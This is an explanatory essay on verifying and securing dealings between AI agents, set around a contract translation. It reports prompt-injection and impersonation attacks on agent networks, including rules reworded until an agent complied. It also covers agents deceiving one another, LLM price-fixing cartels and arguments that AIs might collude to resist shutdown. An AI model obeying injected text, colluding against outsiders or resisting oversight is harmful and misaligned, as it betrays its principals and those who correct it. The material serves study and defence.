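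Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, timed a BAID prototype with three common types of agent. As the chain of linked proofs grew from 1 step to 32, generating the final proof took 39–48 seconds throughout, and checking it took 67–75 milliseconds. The amount of data had a larger effect on proving time, which rose from about 45–52 seconds to 180–190 seconds as the last step grew from 1 to 16 kilobytes, while checking stayed at 67–69 milliseconds. A forty-page translation would be several times larger than anything they tested.

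Proving a leading model's full computation would take far longer than these times, and Zhang and colleagues consider it too demanding for routine use. They propose a light check when the agent starts, periodic proofs in the background, and a full proof of a particular exchange only if it is disputed. This would suit the importer, who could wait several minutes for evidence in a $5,000 claim. But the firm would have to keep the records, and the contract would have to penalise it for failing to produce them.

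### Cheaper checks for a substituted model

If the translation firm rents its model from a provider, the provider could cheat the firm by secretly answering with a cheaper model. The firm can check the answers for signs of this.

Two very different models are easy to tell apart by their outputs. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which software that had learned models' writing styles identified them correctly about 98% of the time. When they used the same approach to distinguish a model from a compressed copy of itself, it did no better than guessing. Asking the model its name didn't help either, since the copy gives the same name and a provider can instruct any model to claim another identity. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

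Some providers report the probability the model assigned to each word it wrote. Cai and colleagues found that these probabilities are the strongest evidence of which model is running that software alone can provide, because they depend closely on the model's weights. But a customer needs its own copy of the promised model to use them, and the provider can stop reporting them.

*API-TAIL* (2026) checks for model substitution using only the text of the answers. It uses a copy of the promised model to measure how surprising each answer is. Differences in an honest provider's settings shift the whole batch of answers together, whereas occasional substitution adds some unusually surprising ones. An audit of 200 requests cost under $0.16 in charges and took a few minutes of computing. When a provider substituted 10% of its answers, the audit caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings.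 The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% across 26 honest services.

At those rates, a cheating provider has about a 3% chance of passing three independent audits (0.31³), but an honest provider has up to a 19% chance of failing at least one. A single failure is therefore a good reason to investigate a provider, but weak grounds for seizing its bond.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes another method, between statistical testing and full proof, in which the provider commits to all the intermediate numbers in a computation and then reveals a small sample for checking. With a 7-billion-parameter model, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took about 12, compared with 388 seconds to prove and 2.36 seconds to check with zkLLM. A single sample can miss cheating, so the method works best when customers use the same provider repeatedly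 and a provider caught cheating is penalized. Each check also reveals a few of the model's weights.

### When every proof succeeds and the agent still cheats

Suppose the translation firm saves on computing by instructing its model to shorten any clause that looks standard. The model reduces the late-payment clause to "the usual terms apply", leaving out the charge of 2% per week. The importer's agent then runs its checks:

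1. The signature on the translation is valid.
2. A reputable authority's certificate ties the key to the translation firm.
3. The attestation report comes from a genuine chip and lists the approved software.
4. The zero-knowledge proof shows that the promised model produced this exact text from the contract and the firm's secret instructions.

All four results are correct, but the importer will still owe $5,000 if it pays five weeks late. The cheating came from the instructions, which the proof treats as part of the input. The importer could insist on seeing them, but the firm could then train the same behavior into the weights before committing to them. The importer would know exactly which weights the agent used but still couldn't predict its behavior from them. Even if neither the weights nor the instructions were designed to cheat, text hidden in the contract could take control of the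 agent.

If the proofs show that the tested copy and the working agent have the same fingerprint, the firm can't have swapped in a different model or rewritten the instructions between the test and the job. The importer's test results then apply to the working agent, except where the agent can tell a test from a real job. The firm also can't blame an intruder or somebody else's model in a later dispute.

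An AI with no principal could also use these methods, but attestation suits it badly. If the AI controls its own machines, it could tamper with them, as a dishonest firm could. A zero-knowledge proof would be better evidence in that case, because it doesn't depend on who guards the hardware.

### Auditors, notaries and arms inspectors

People have long paid outsiders to verify claims they can't check themselves. These arrangements differ in who pays and what the verifier gets to see.

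| Verifier | Who usually pays | Secrets it sees | What it confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial auditor | the company under audit | accounts and contracts | the accounts are broadly accurate |
| Notary | the person who needs the document | identity papers and the document | who signed, and in some countries also that the document is legally sound |
| Arms inspector | the governments in the treaty | whatever the treaty allows | the weapons match what each side declared |

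A certificate authority does roughly what a notary does. Both can confirm who signed a translation, but not whether the translation is any good. Judging the agent is closer to auditing, where auditors have a conflict of interest because the companies they audit pay them. Arthur Andersen audited Enron while earning large consulting fees from it, until Enron collapsed in 2001. The importer has the same reason to worry if the translation firm chooses and pays whoever approves its agent's fingerprint.

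Secrecy is the other difficulty. *INTCC* (2026) notes that a company under inspection may see the auditor as a threat to its trade secrets. Arms inspectors face an extreme version of this problem, since a close look at a warhead could reveal how to build one. In the 1990s, American, Russian and international experts worked on a device that measures a warhead's radiation but shows the inspectors only a red or green light. The owner has to be sure that the device leaks nothing else, and the inspectors have to be sure that nobody has rigged the light.

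An AI inspector could work in a similar way. In Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on its questions. The auditor examines one side's confidential data and gives both sides a report, including its confidence that it saw everything relevant. The auditor's operator then deletes the data. Joint hiring reduces the conflict of interest, and deletion protects confidentiality in a way no human auditor can, because people can't choose to forget what they have read.

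Attestation could make an auditor's promise to forget the data believable. Both sides would inspect the auditor's software, confirm that it has no way to store or send the data, and check that the enclave is running the version they inspected. *Double Blind Evals* applies this idea to safety audits where each side has secrets. Every participant does its own checking, so none has to accept another's verdict. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI auditor in an enclave answers a verifier's questions about private material. The auditor encrypts its detailed reasoning so that only the audited party can read it, and that party can later produce it in court.

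The answers can reveal secrets. If the importer may ask whether the translation agent would accept less than a given price, it can find the agent's lowest price between $1 and $60, to the nearest dollar, with six questions, because six yes-or-no answers can distinguish 64 possibilities. *Agentic Witnessing* counts the questions, which makes a limit possible. Forethought suggests agreeing on the exact questions in advance, which is even safer.

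An AI inspector that forgets would therefore improve on human auditors mainly where secrecy prevents an inspection. It would be cheap enough for small deals, and a firm might show it files that it would never show a rival's accountant. The inspector could still make mistakes, and if it ran on a model similar to the agent under inspection, it might miss the same faults the agent does. The enclave would also have to withstand attacks by the machine's owner.

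Fake evidence is a harder problem, because an AI in an enclave sees only the files it is given, and a dishonest firm could prepare a complete set of false ones. A human inspector can arrive unannounced, open cupboards and talk to employees. Forethought considers the most useful versions of this approach technically difficult for now, and suggests starting with prototypes that try to detect whether their surroundings are real.

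## Security: deceptive messages, takeovers and shared weaknesses

Forged files can mislead an AI inspector about the facts. A file can also contain an instruction that the inspector follows as if its operator had written it. Any message between agents carries both risks, so the channel the importer's agent and the translation agent need to make a deal can also be used to attack either of them.

### Instructions and data in one text

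A language model receives its principal's instructions, a stranger's message and a document to translate as one sequence of tokens. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing instructions in the model's input that the model follows instead of its principal's. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve it.

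Older software had a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which a website treated something a visitor typed as a command to its database. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. Language models have no such separation, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Developers can label outside text as data or train a model to give its instructions priority, but the model still "inherently does not distinguish between the two". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the centre's warning that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection.

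The centre suggests thinking of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a helper that an outsider can talk into misusing its authority. If nobody can rule out the confusion, it makes sense to limit the authority. A purchasing agent that can spend at most $60 and can't open the importer's other files can lose only $60 to a successful injection, but these limits also make it less useful than an agent with wider access.

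### Three ways a message can do harm

A lying partner, a hijacked partner and a corrupted referee call for different safeguards.

| Threat | Translation example | What people do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Lying partner | the translation agent claims to have checked every clause but hasn't | get a second opinion, ask for references, punish fraud |
| Hijacked partner | text hidden in the contract makes the translation agent send the importer's data to a stranger | call back on a known number, require two signatures, cap spending |
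| Corrupted referee | text hidden in the translation makes the evaluator approve it | exclude judges with an interest, punish bribery, allow appeals |

Reputation helps against a habitual liar but much less against a hijacked agent, which may have a record of honest behavior up to the moment it was hijacked. The hijacked agent also signs its messages with its genuine key, and attestation would correctly show that it is running the approved software.

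The importer may not know which threat it faces, or whether anyone intended harm. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) distinguishes agents that follow the rules but make mistakes from agents that deliberately break them, and notes that other agents can't tell the two apart.

### The lone liar and the lone witness

In its August 2026 study, Anthropic tested whether its Claude models could spot a liar. A listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't see. It relied on four scripted scouts, each reporting part of the truth. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

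When the scout lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing routes stayed near 0.85, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62. Newer models generally did better. The scout was an easy opponent, though, because it lied at a steady rate, whereas a swindler would be more likely to tell the truth until a large payment was at stake.

In another experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but individual agents had private facts showing that the other was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. A majority voted for the better option in about 85% of trials with Mythos 5 and in 17–36% with the other models, over 400 trials per model.

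Tossing a coin would have given the right answer half the time. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly in nearly every trial, so the agents could reason well enough. But in groups, they either didn't mention their private facts or didn't press them once the others seemed to agree, a well-known failing of human committees too.

Agents can't improve in both experiments just by becoming more or less suspicious, because an agent does better in the scout experiment by disregarding a report that conflicts with the rest, and better in the group experiment by believing one. Suppose an agent accepts any such report with probability q. It is right with probability 1 − q when the report is a lie and q when the report is true and decisive. Raising q from 0.3 to 0.7 increases its accuracy on decisive truths from 30% to 70% but reduces its accuracy on lies from 70% to 30%. If lies and decisive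 truths are equally common, the agent is right half the time whatever q is.

To do better, the agent has to tell the two cases apart. One clue is whether the others could have known. The honest scouts had seen some of the same things as the liar and contradicted it, whereas the other group members had never received the private fact. But a liar who understands this will claim to know something that nobody else could have seen.

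People handle the problem partly through rules. Anthropic points out that courts discount testimony from witnesses with an interest in the outcome but protect a lone witness, and that people who lie suffer later from a damaged reputation. An agent can also ask for evidence it can check. If the translation agent warns of an unusual penalty on page 31, the importer's agent can send that page to another translator.

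### Manipulation in a simulated market

Agents that shop for people receive many sales messages, some of them false. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, where customers' agents search for businesses, question the businesses' agents and pay them. The businesses were fictional restaurants and contractors. The researchers ran one market with 33 customers and 99 businesses, and another with 100 customers and 300 businesses.

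To test AI models' resistance to manipulation, researchers gave some businesses dishonest descriptions. These contained fake credentials, invented popularity, scare stories about competitors, or one of two prompt injections, the stronger of which posed as an emergency. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted too, and the manipulative businesses usually received less than 1 payment out of a possible 3, though the stronger injection raised this to 1.6 for Gemini in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o and two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, injections often diverted every payment to the manipulative business, and the other tactics also worked.

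These models date from 2025, and today's best models probably resist such crude attacks better. But every model, including those that resisted false claims, strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60–100% of the time and the third offer hardly ever. The researchers estimated that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Even Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer in some conditions, so a dishonest business could win its custom by replying quickly, without deceiving it.

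Longer lists of search results also led to worse purchases. When the list grew from 3 businesses to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. A seller might exploit this by flooding the market with listings.

### Attacks that pass from agent to agent

One hijacked agent can hijack others, because an agent may accept an instruction from another agent that it would refuse from an outside source. *When Child Inherits* (2026) cites research in which models resisted an injection sent to them directly but complied when another agent made the same request.

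Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports attacks of this kind on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, posted on forums, exchanged messages and traded. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to variants of GPT-5, and had built up weeks of history.

The researchers sent one agent a message, disguised as a game, with instructions to hand over private data and pass the message on. All six agents in the test group did so. The message kept circulating for more than twelve minutes and stopped only when the agents reached their activity limits. By then it had used over 100 model calls, which the victims' principals had to pay for. The platform made agents wait 30 minutes between forum posts, but this evidently didn't slow private messages.

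The researchers also had one agent post a false accusation against another and nudged a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented their own evidence. An agent that called it a witch hunt got more downvotes than upvotes. Gossip increased cooperation in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, but here it led agents to punish one that had done nothing wrong. Nothing on the platform connected the accusation to the attacker.

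A third attack, a small Sybil attack, corrupted the way agents checked a claim. Three fake accounts each told an agent about the same invented audit and named the other two as people who could confirm it, so an agent that checked was asking the attackers. Many agents complied. One sent a structured summary of its private conversations, and another added text from the attackers to its own standing instructions.

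Microsoft also saw a small share of agents adopt habits that limited how far attacks spread. The six-out-of-six result is striking, but such a small sample is weak evidence of how often these attacks would succeed elsewhere.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. One researcher took on the display name of an agent's owner. In a channel where they had already talked, the agent noticed the change because the underlying account number was different. In a new private channel, it had no record of the earlier conversation. It accepted the impostor as its owner, deleted its own memory files and handed over control.

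Another researcher persuaded the same agent to keep its rules in a document that the researcher could edit. When the researcher later added harmful rules, the agent refused about half the time, so the researcher reworded them until it complied. The agent also shared the document with another agent without being asked, which could have spread the attack.

Many other attempts failed. An agent refused to broadcast a malicious message to other agents and dismissed more than 14 versions of a fake claim to authority. In another case, one agent warned a second that a researcher was asking both of them for suspicious favours. The second said it would stop complying, although the researchers found no lasting record of that commitment in its memory.

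The agents had more access than the makers of their software recommend, and the study was designed to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often they do. But people also attack agents outside the laboratory. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* reports an analysis of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which found that many agents had orders to scam or hack the others. According to the article, votes and comments there had no effect on the agents, so false accusations may spread less easily there than they did on Microsoft's platform.

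### How many faulty agents a group can tolerate

If any single agent might be lying or hijacked, the importer could leave the decision to a group. In 1982, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport and two colleagues worked out how many honest members such a group needs. They imagined Byzantine generals, some of them traitors, who must agree by messenger whether to attack. A Byzantine fault now means any misbehaviour, including telling different members different things. If messages are unsigned, the group can be sure of reaching agreement only if fewer than a third of its members are faulty.

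Suppose three evaluators, A, B and C, are deciding whether to release the importer's payment. A announces a decision. The honest evaluators must all do the same thing, and if A is honest, they must do what A announced. A tells B to release the money, but C reports that A said to refuse. If C is lying, B has to release the money. But B would see the same messages if A had told B and C different things, so B has to release it in that case too. By the same reasoning, C has to refuse. So if A tells them different things, B and C do opposite things even though both are honest.

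Adding a fourth evaluator, D, solves the problem. B, C and D tell one another what A said and go with the majority. If A is the liar, the other three compare the same three messages and so reach the same decision. If C is the liar, B and D each have two true messages and one false one. In general, the total number of evaluators must be more than three times the number of faulty ones, so a group of ten can tolerate three faulty members, but tolerating four would take a group of thirteen.

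Signatures make agreement easier, because C can no longer misreport what A said. They don't stop a hijacked agent from signing false statements, and they don't help if most of the evaluators are wrong about the translation.

Suppose that four of the ten evaluators run on the same model, that one line of hidden text hijacks all four, and that any decision needs seven votes. Any two sets of seven drawn from ten share at least four members. If only three evaluators were hijacked, at least one of those four would be honest and wouldn't vote both ways, so the group couldn't approve two contradictory decisions. But four hijacked evaluators can get both approved if the six honest ones are split three and three, by voting "pay" with one half and "refund" with the other. Each decision then has seven votes, and each half of the honest evaluators believes the matter is settled.

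Sharing a model also makes this failure much more likely. If each evaluator has a 10% chance of falling for a given attack, and they fail independently, at least four of the ten will fall for it about 1.3% of the time. If four of them always fail together, the chance is about 10%. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this monoculture collapse and describes systems built on a single base model as the status quo, since varying the models costs money and loses the benefits of standardisation.

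*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) goes further and argues that the classical guarantees don't apply to language-model agents, because their answers vary at random, nobody can follow their reasoning, and the number of compromised agents can grow as an infection spreads. This seems slightly too strong, since the arithmetic of voting is the same for any kind of voter. But the importer can't be sure that the number of faulty evaluators will stay at three.

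Some groups do better than the rule suggests. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports experiments in which language-model agents solving school mathematics problems kept their agreement with up to six malicious members, or 85.7% of the group. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns agents that have to rely on what others tell them. The honest agents in these experiments could presumably solve the problems themselves. Evaluators who can read Korean well are in a similar position, unlike those who have to rely on a colleague's reading.

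### Whether different models make a group safer

Using ten different models would stop an attacker from capturing four evaluators through one model's weakness, but it would also give the attacker ten models to search for a weakness. Which effect is larger depends on how many models the attacker has to fool. The table uses an assumed 10% chance that an attack fools each model.

| The attack succeeds if it fools | Three copies that always fail together | Three models that fail independently |
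|---|---|---|
| any one of the three | 10% | 27% |
| at least two | 10% | 2.8% |
| all three | 10% | 0.1% |

The importer should therefore prefer different models when several must approve a payment. It shouldn't show three models the highest price it would pay, because a leak from any one of them would reveal it.

Real models fall somewhere between the two columns because models from rival developers share many of their errors. They may also share weaknesses to attack. In the Microsoft market, the same injections worked on models from both OpenAI and Alibaba. The importer could add a small, freely downloadable model, since the errors of such models tend to differ more from those of the leading models. But the small models in the Microsoft market were among the easiest to hijack.

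King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) is more optimistic. The researchers argue that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible for a sufficiently powerful AI, meaning that no such system will always do what people want. They propose a varied population of AIs that keep one another in check. In experiments, they gave models different roles and tried to push them towards extreme positions. Commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude were hard to push, while open models were easier to influence and expressed a wider range of views.

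The researchers count this openness to influence as a strength because other AIs can correct a model that goes wrong. But an attacker can also influence the model. The experiment concerned opinions on ethical questions, so it is weak evidence of how well a group would resist a thief.

### Compared with human fraud and bribery

People fall for lies and false authority too, and a fraudster can send the same email to a million of them. Agents differ partly because they act faster. Someone who gets three messages about an unexpected audit may wait a day before replying or mention it to a colleague. On Microsoft's platform, an agent received three such messages within eight seconds and answered them without consulting anyone. Banks sometimes hold unusual payments for a day so that a person can review them. Agents could hold large payments in the same way, though they would lose some of their speed.

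Copies make the difference larger. A con artist's story works on some people and not others, and he can't practise on his victim beforehand. An attacker who can rent or download the translation agent's model can test messages in private until one works, then send it to all 300 of the firm's instances. It may not work on every instance, because their contexts differ and their outputs are partly random. If it works half the time, it will hijack about 150 of them, or about 290 with five independent attempts at each.

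Repairs can spread as widely as weaknesses. Once the developer finds a fix, every copy can receive it the same day, whereas people have to learn about a new scam one at a time.

Hijacking an AI evaluator differs greatly from bribing a human judge. A judge weighs a bribe against a salary and the risk of prison, so good pay and harsh penalties make judges more expensive to bribe. Neither deters the hijacking of an AI evaluator, which receives no bribe, so investigators also have no payment to trace. Bribing one judge leaves the others honest, but a line of text that sways one evaluator can go into every translation and may sway every copy of that evaluator.

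Punishment has to fall on whoever wrote the text, and finding them is difficult when the text has passed through several firms' agents, because each agent has a record only of the message it received and the one it sent. This is an example of the failures Reid and colleagues warn about, which no single organisation's controls can reach. To trace the attack, the importer would need to see the translation firm's logs, and the translation firm would need to see its supplier's.

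## Collusion: coordination against outsiders

A hijacked agent harms its own principal or its partner. Agents that deal honestly with each other can also harm people outside the deal.

### Who counts as an outsider

In the simplest case, the outsiders are customers, as when translation firms' agents all hold their price at $90. Agents can also collude against their principals, for example if a translation agent and an evaluator agree to approve each other's careless work. In the most speculative case, advanced AIs with their own goals act together against people in general.

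Coordination can harm outsiders without being objectionable. Translation firms might share a list of customers who don't pay, which is bad for those customers but helps keep prices low for everyone else. If the same firms shared a list of customers who had asked for discounts, so that every firm could refuse them, no customer would benefit. A rough test is whether customers would have accepted the practice before knowing how it would affect them.

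### Why the same tools support a cartel

Suppose three translation firms share 30 jobs a day, and $60 is the competitive price, which covers their costs and a normal profit. If all three charge $90, each gets ten jobs and makes an extra $300 a day. A firm that quotes $89 wins all 30 jobs and makes an extra $870 that day. But if the others then go back to $60 for good, it misses out on the extra $300 every later day, and after two of those days it is worse off than if it had kept to $90.

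With ten firms, each earns only $90 a day from the cartel, so a firm that undercuts takes about nine days to lose more than it gained. Larger cartels are therefore harder to hold together. But fast agents can offset this. If they check each other's prices every minute and respond at once, the firm that undercuts probably won't win even one extra job.

Everything that makes cheating unprofitable in honest trade has a similar use in a cartel:

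| Tool | In honest trade | In a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | recalls who did careless work | recalls who undercut |
| Monitoring | checks translations | watches rivals' prices |
| Punishment | refuses to deal with cheats | starts a price war |
| Communication | warns others about cheats | settles on a minimum price |
| Bond | compensates a customer for bad work | compensates the other members if a firm charges less than $90 |

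The last row is particularly worrying. Human cartels can't enforce their agreements in court because the agreements are illegal, but a smart contract can enforce an agreement without a court. It can easily check whether an advertised price is below $90, though it can't judge whether a translation is careful. Automated enforcement may therefore work better for a price-fixing cartel than for the translation job.

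### Drexler's argument that varied AIs can check one another

People who hope to use AIs to supervise other AIs need some assurance that the supervisors won't join in. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that designers can provide it. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he adapts the argument from an earlier report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It concerns AIs far more capable than people that answer questions, including questions about safety, and that might lie in pursuit of goals of their own. The argument runs roughly as follows:

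1. **Numbers.** Collusion is harder when more AIs have to take part, especially if a single defector can ruin it.
2. **Variety.** It is also harder among AIs with different histories, knowledge and roles, and harder still if some of them have opposing objectives.
3. **Isolation.** It is harder when AIs can exchange few messages, make one-off decisions, and know little about their situation or each other's strategies.
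4. **Control.** Designers can create all these conditions, and have ordinary reasons to do so. Competing proposals and independent critics produce better answers, and systems with fewer connections are easier to manage.
5. **Conclusion.** Designers can therefore prevent AIs from colluding to deceive people, and can use AIs they don't trust to check one another.

If ten AI auditors each have a 70% chance of joining a cover-up and decide independently, all ten join only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰), compared with 70% for copies that always decide alike. The rate for real models would fall between the two.

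Drexler claims only that some arrangements of AIs can prevent collusion. He is answering people who say that every group of sufficiently capable AIs would collude, so an example of a badly designed group that colludes doesn't refute him.

### Yudkowsky's reply and the colonial comparison

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of catastrophe from advanced AI, replied that designers can't expect to outwit the AIs in this way. If twenty AIs much smarter than people would all do better by cooperating than by all defecting, they will look for a way to cooperate, and may find one that no designer has thought of. They could predict one another's reasoning and cooperate with any AI that seemed likely enough to cooperate in return. People would be left out because they couldn't predict the AIs well enough to join.

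AIs wouldn't need similar goals to collude against people. If two AIs want the same resources for entirely different purposes, and people are about to switch both off, each would prefer an even chance of getting everything to certain shutdown. Both therefore gain by resisting together and tossing a coin for the resources. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* also argues against the hope that AIs with no loyalty to each other would be as likely to betray one another as to betray people.

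Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, compares AIs coordinating against people to European colonialism. The European powers fought each other constantly, yet they divided much of Africa and Asia between them with relatively little fighting over the division. Someone in a colonised country who expected the rules that kept peace among Europeans to protect other nations too would have been disastrously wrong. Kokotajlo expects that AIs with different designs, owners and instructions could compete fiercely and still make a deal that leaves people out.

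The comparison is good evidence that rivalry inside a group doesn't protect outsiders, but weaker evidence that collusion is inevitable, because the European powers had embassies, treaties and long experience of negotiating with each other, and nobody could keep them apart. Outsiders could also sometimes exploit the rivalry. Siam lost territory but stayed independent partly by playing Britain and France off against each other.

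Drexler and his critics can agree that collusion depends on circumstances, but they disagree about the fourth premise, that designers can control those circumstances however capable the AIs become. Yudkowsky accepts that people might keep relatively weak AIs from cooperating, but doubts that such AIs could do enough to protect the world before stronger ones arrive. Drexler replies that these weaker AIs could help build strong defences before then.

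Experiments on current models cannot settle what much smarter AIs would do. The argument also concerns a group of AIs that somebody has designed, whereas nobody designs an open market as a whole. In an open market, sellers may be few, they set prices repeatedly, and everyone can see the results. Drexler lists all three conditions as helping collusion.

### Agents that set prices

Research on pricing programs predates language models. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs learning by trial and error could reach prices above the competitive level without communicating. The programs learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price. However, *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that such programs often need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them. Language models need no special training, and in 2024 Fish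 and colleagues found that agents running on GPT-4 raised prices quickly.

Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game in which each paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents used a public board of listings to match each other's prices to the penny.

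The agreement on minimum prices is clear evidence of collusion. The matching prices are harder to interpret, because competing sellers of identical goods may also charge the same price, and Anthropic doesn't say how high these prices were. Its other experiments in the same study used only Claude models, so the result is probably weak evidence about sellers that run on different models.

Lee (2026) tested such sellers in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. Four agents set prices for 200 rounds with no way to communicate. Each saw everyone's prices for the past 20 rounds and had instructions to maximise its long-run profit. The product cost 1 to make, the competitive price was 1.33, and a monopolist would have charged 2.05. The models were the cheapest from each of four developers, with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum. Lee ran each combination 20 times. On the profit scale below, 0 is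 the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level.

| Four sellers | Profit | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| All Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| All DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| All GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
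| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Using different models didn't reliably prevent high prices. Profit averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that chance could explain. The most profitable market combined models from Google and Anthropic. The market with one of each model had profits close to the competitive level, but the variety of models may not be the reason, because that market included a GPT seller and prices seldom settled in any market that had one.

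Low profits sometimes came with high prices. The GPT sellers' prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying, which left customers worse off than a monopoly would have.

The sellers mostly didn't behave like members of a classic cartel. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, prices fell for about 30 rounds, and then both models largely stopped reacting. When a rival newly undercut them after that, Gemini lowered its price in the next round only 22% of the time and Claude 18%. DeepSeek benefited from this. In its market with Gemini, it charged an average of six cents less and had a profit score of 0.87, compared with Gemini's 0.59. A principal who noticed would have a reason to switch to a model that undercuts, and high prices might not survive many such switches if the other sellers seldom respond.

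### What makes high prices harder to keep

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested other differences between sellers. Most of their agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers told "patient" agents to care about long-run profit and "short-sighted" agents to care about immediate profit. They ran each combination ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds.

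| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent, one older trial-and-error program | 2–8% |
| One patient agent on the 32-billion model, one on a 14-billion version | 21% |

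These results support Drexler's first premise, at least with more than three sellers, and part of his second. Differences in goals and knowledge weakened collusion, but a difference in model size didn't. The larger model set a high price early, and the smaller one learned to follow it. Differences in agents' objectives and information may therefore do more to prevent collusion than differences in their weights.

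Whether agents keep prices high can also depend on what information they see and how they give their answers. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer, so competition should push prices close to cost. Agents that saw the full price history and chose one price each round could still keep prices high. Agents that saw only summaries, and occasionally chose a set of probabilities for different prices, moved towards the competitive level when they played each other. An inspector who checked only the model and its instructions could miss this difference.

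None of these experiments covers the newest and most capable models, and real sellers face changing costs and customers. The strongest field evidence that Lee cites comes from simpler software at German petrol stations. Profit margins rose in local markets with two competing stations after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test exchanged messages on an unauthorised shared board. The agents all came from one developer, so the incident doesn't show coordination between different developers' models.

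### What competition law can reach

Competition law bans agreements between competitors to fix prices. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes explicit collusion, where sellers communicate through a side channel, from tacit collusion, where they use only public market information. The law is much better equipped to deal with explicit collusion.

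Two petrol stations facing each other across a road can see each other's prices, so one can raise its price and the other can follow without any agreement. Prosecutors would struggle to distinguish this from two stations responding separately to a rise in the cost of fuel. A court would also struggle to say what the stations should do differently, since it can hardly order a business to ignore its competitor's prices. Lee notes that existing law generally requires an agreement, which makes it unclear whether the law covers agents that arrive at high prices by themselves.

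Anthropic's two markets fall on either side of this line. In the one with a private channel, investigators could read the messages in which the agents agreed on minimum prices. They would still have to persuade a court that the agents' agreement was also their principals' agreement, even if perhaps no person had known about it. In the market with only a public board, investigators would find no such messages. Keppo and colleagues report that a senior official at the US Department of Justice has warned of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement".

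Regulators can target the conditions that make collusion easier instead of proving an agreement. The Department of Justice's settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, targeted the use of competitors' private data in pricing algorithms. The experiment with unequal access to past prices offers some support for this approach. But when Keppo and colleagues repeated it with GPT-5-mini, prices fell only from 57% to 42% above the competitive level, so restricting data may not be enough.

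A marketplace can go further than the law because it can make rules about results. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a game where two agents choose how much of several products to sell. The agents can collude by dividing the products between them, so each faces less competition. The study compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each: no rules against collusion, a written ban in the agents' instructions, and software that checked the public results for signs of collusion and applied penalties announced in advance.

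Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules and 5.6% of runs with enforced penalties. A written ban did not reliably reduce it. Three of the six pairings in the experiment combined models from different developers.

The failure of the written ban conflicts with another of Keppo and colleagues' results. When they told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, two patient agents' prices fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it. The difference may come from the wording, the models or the game, so a ban in the instructions is hard to rely on. A seller may also not want to include one, and an outsider can't easily check whether it has.

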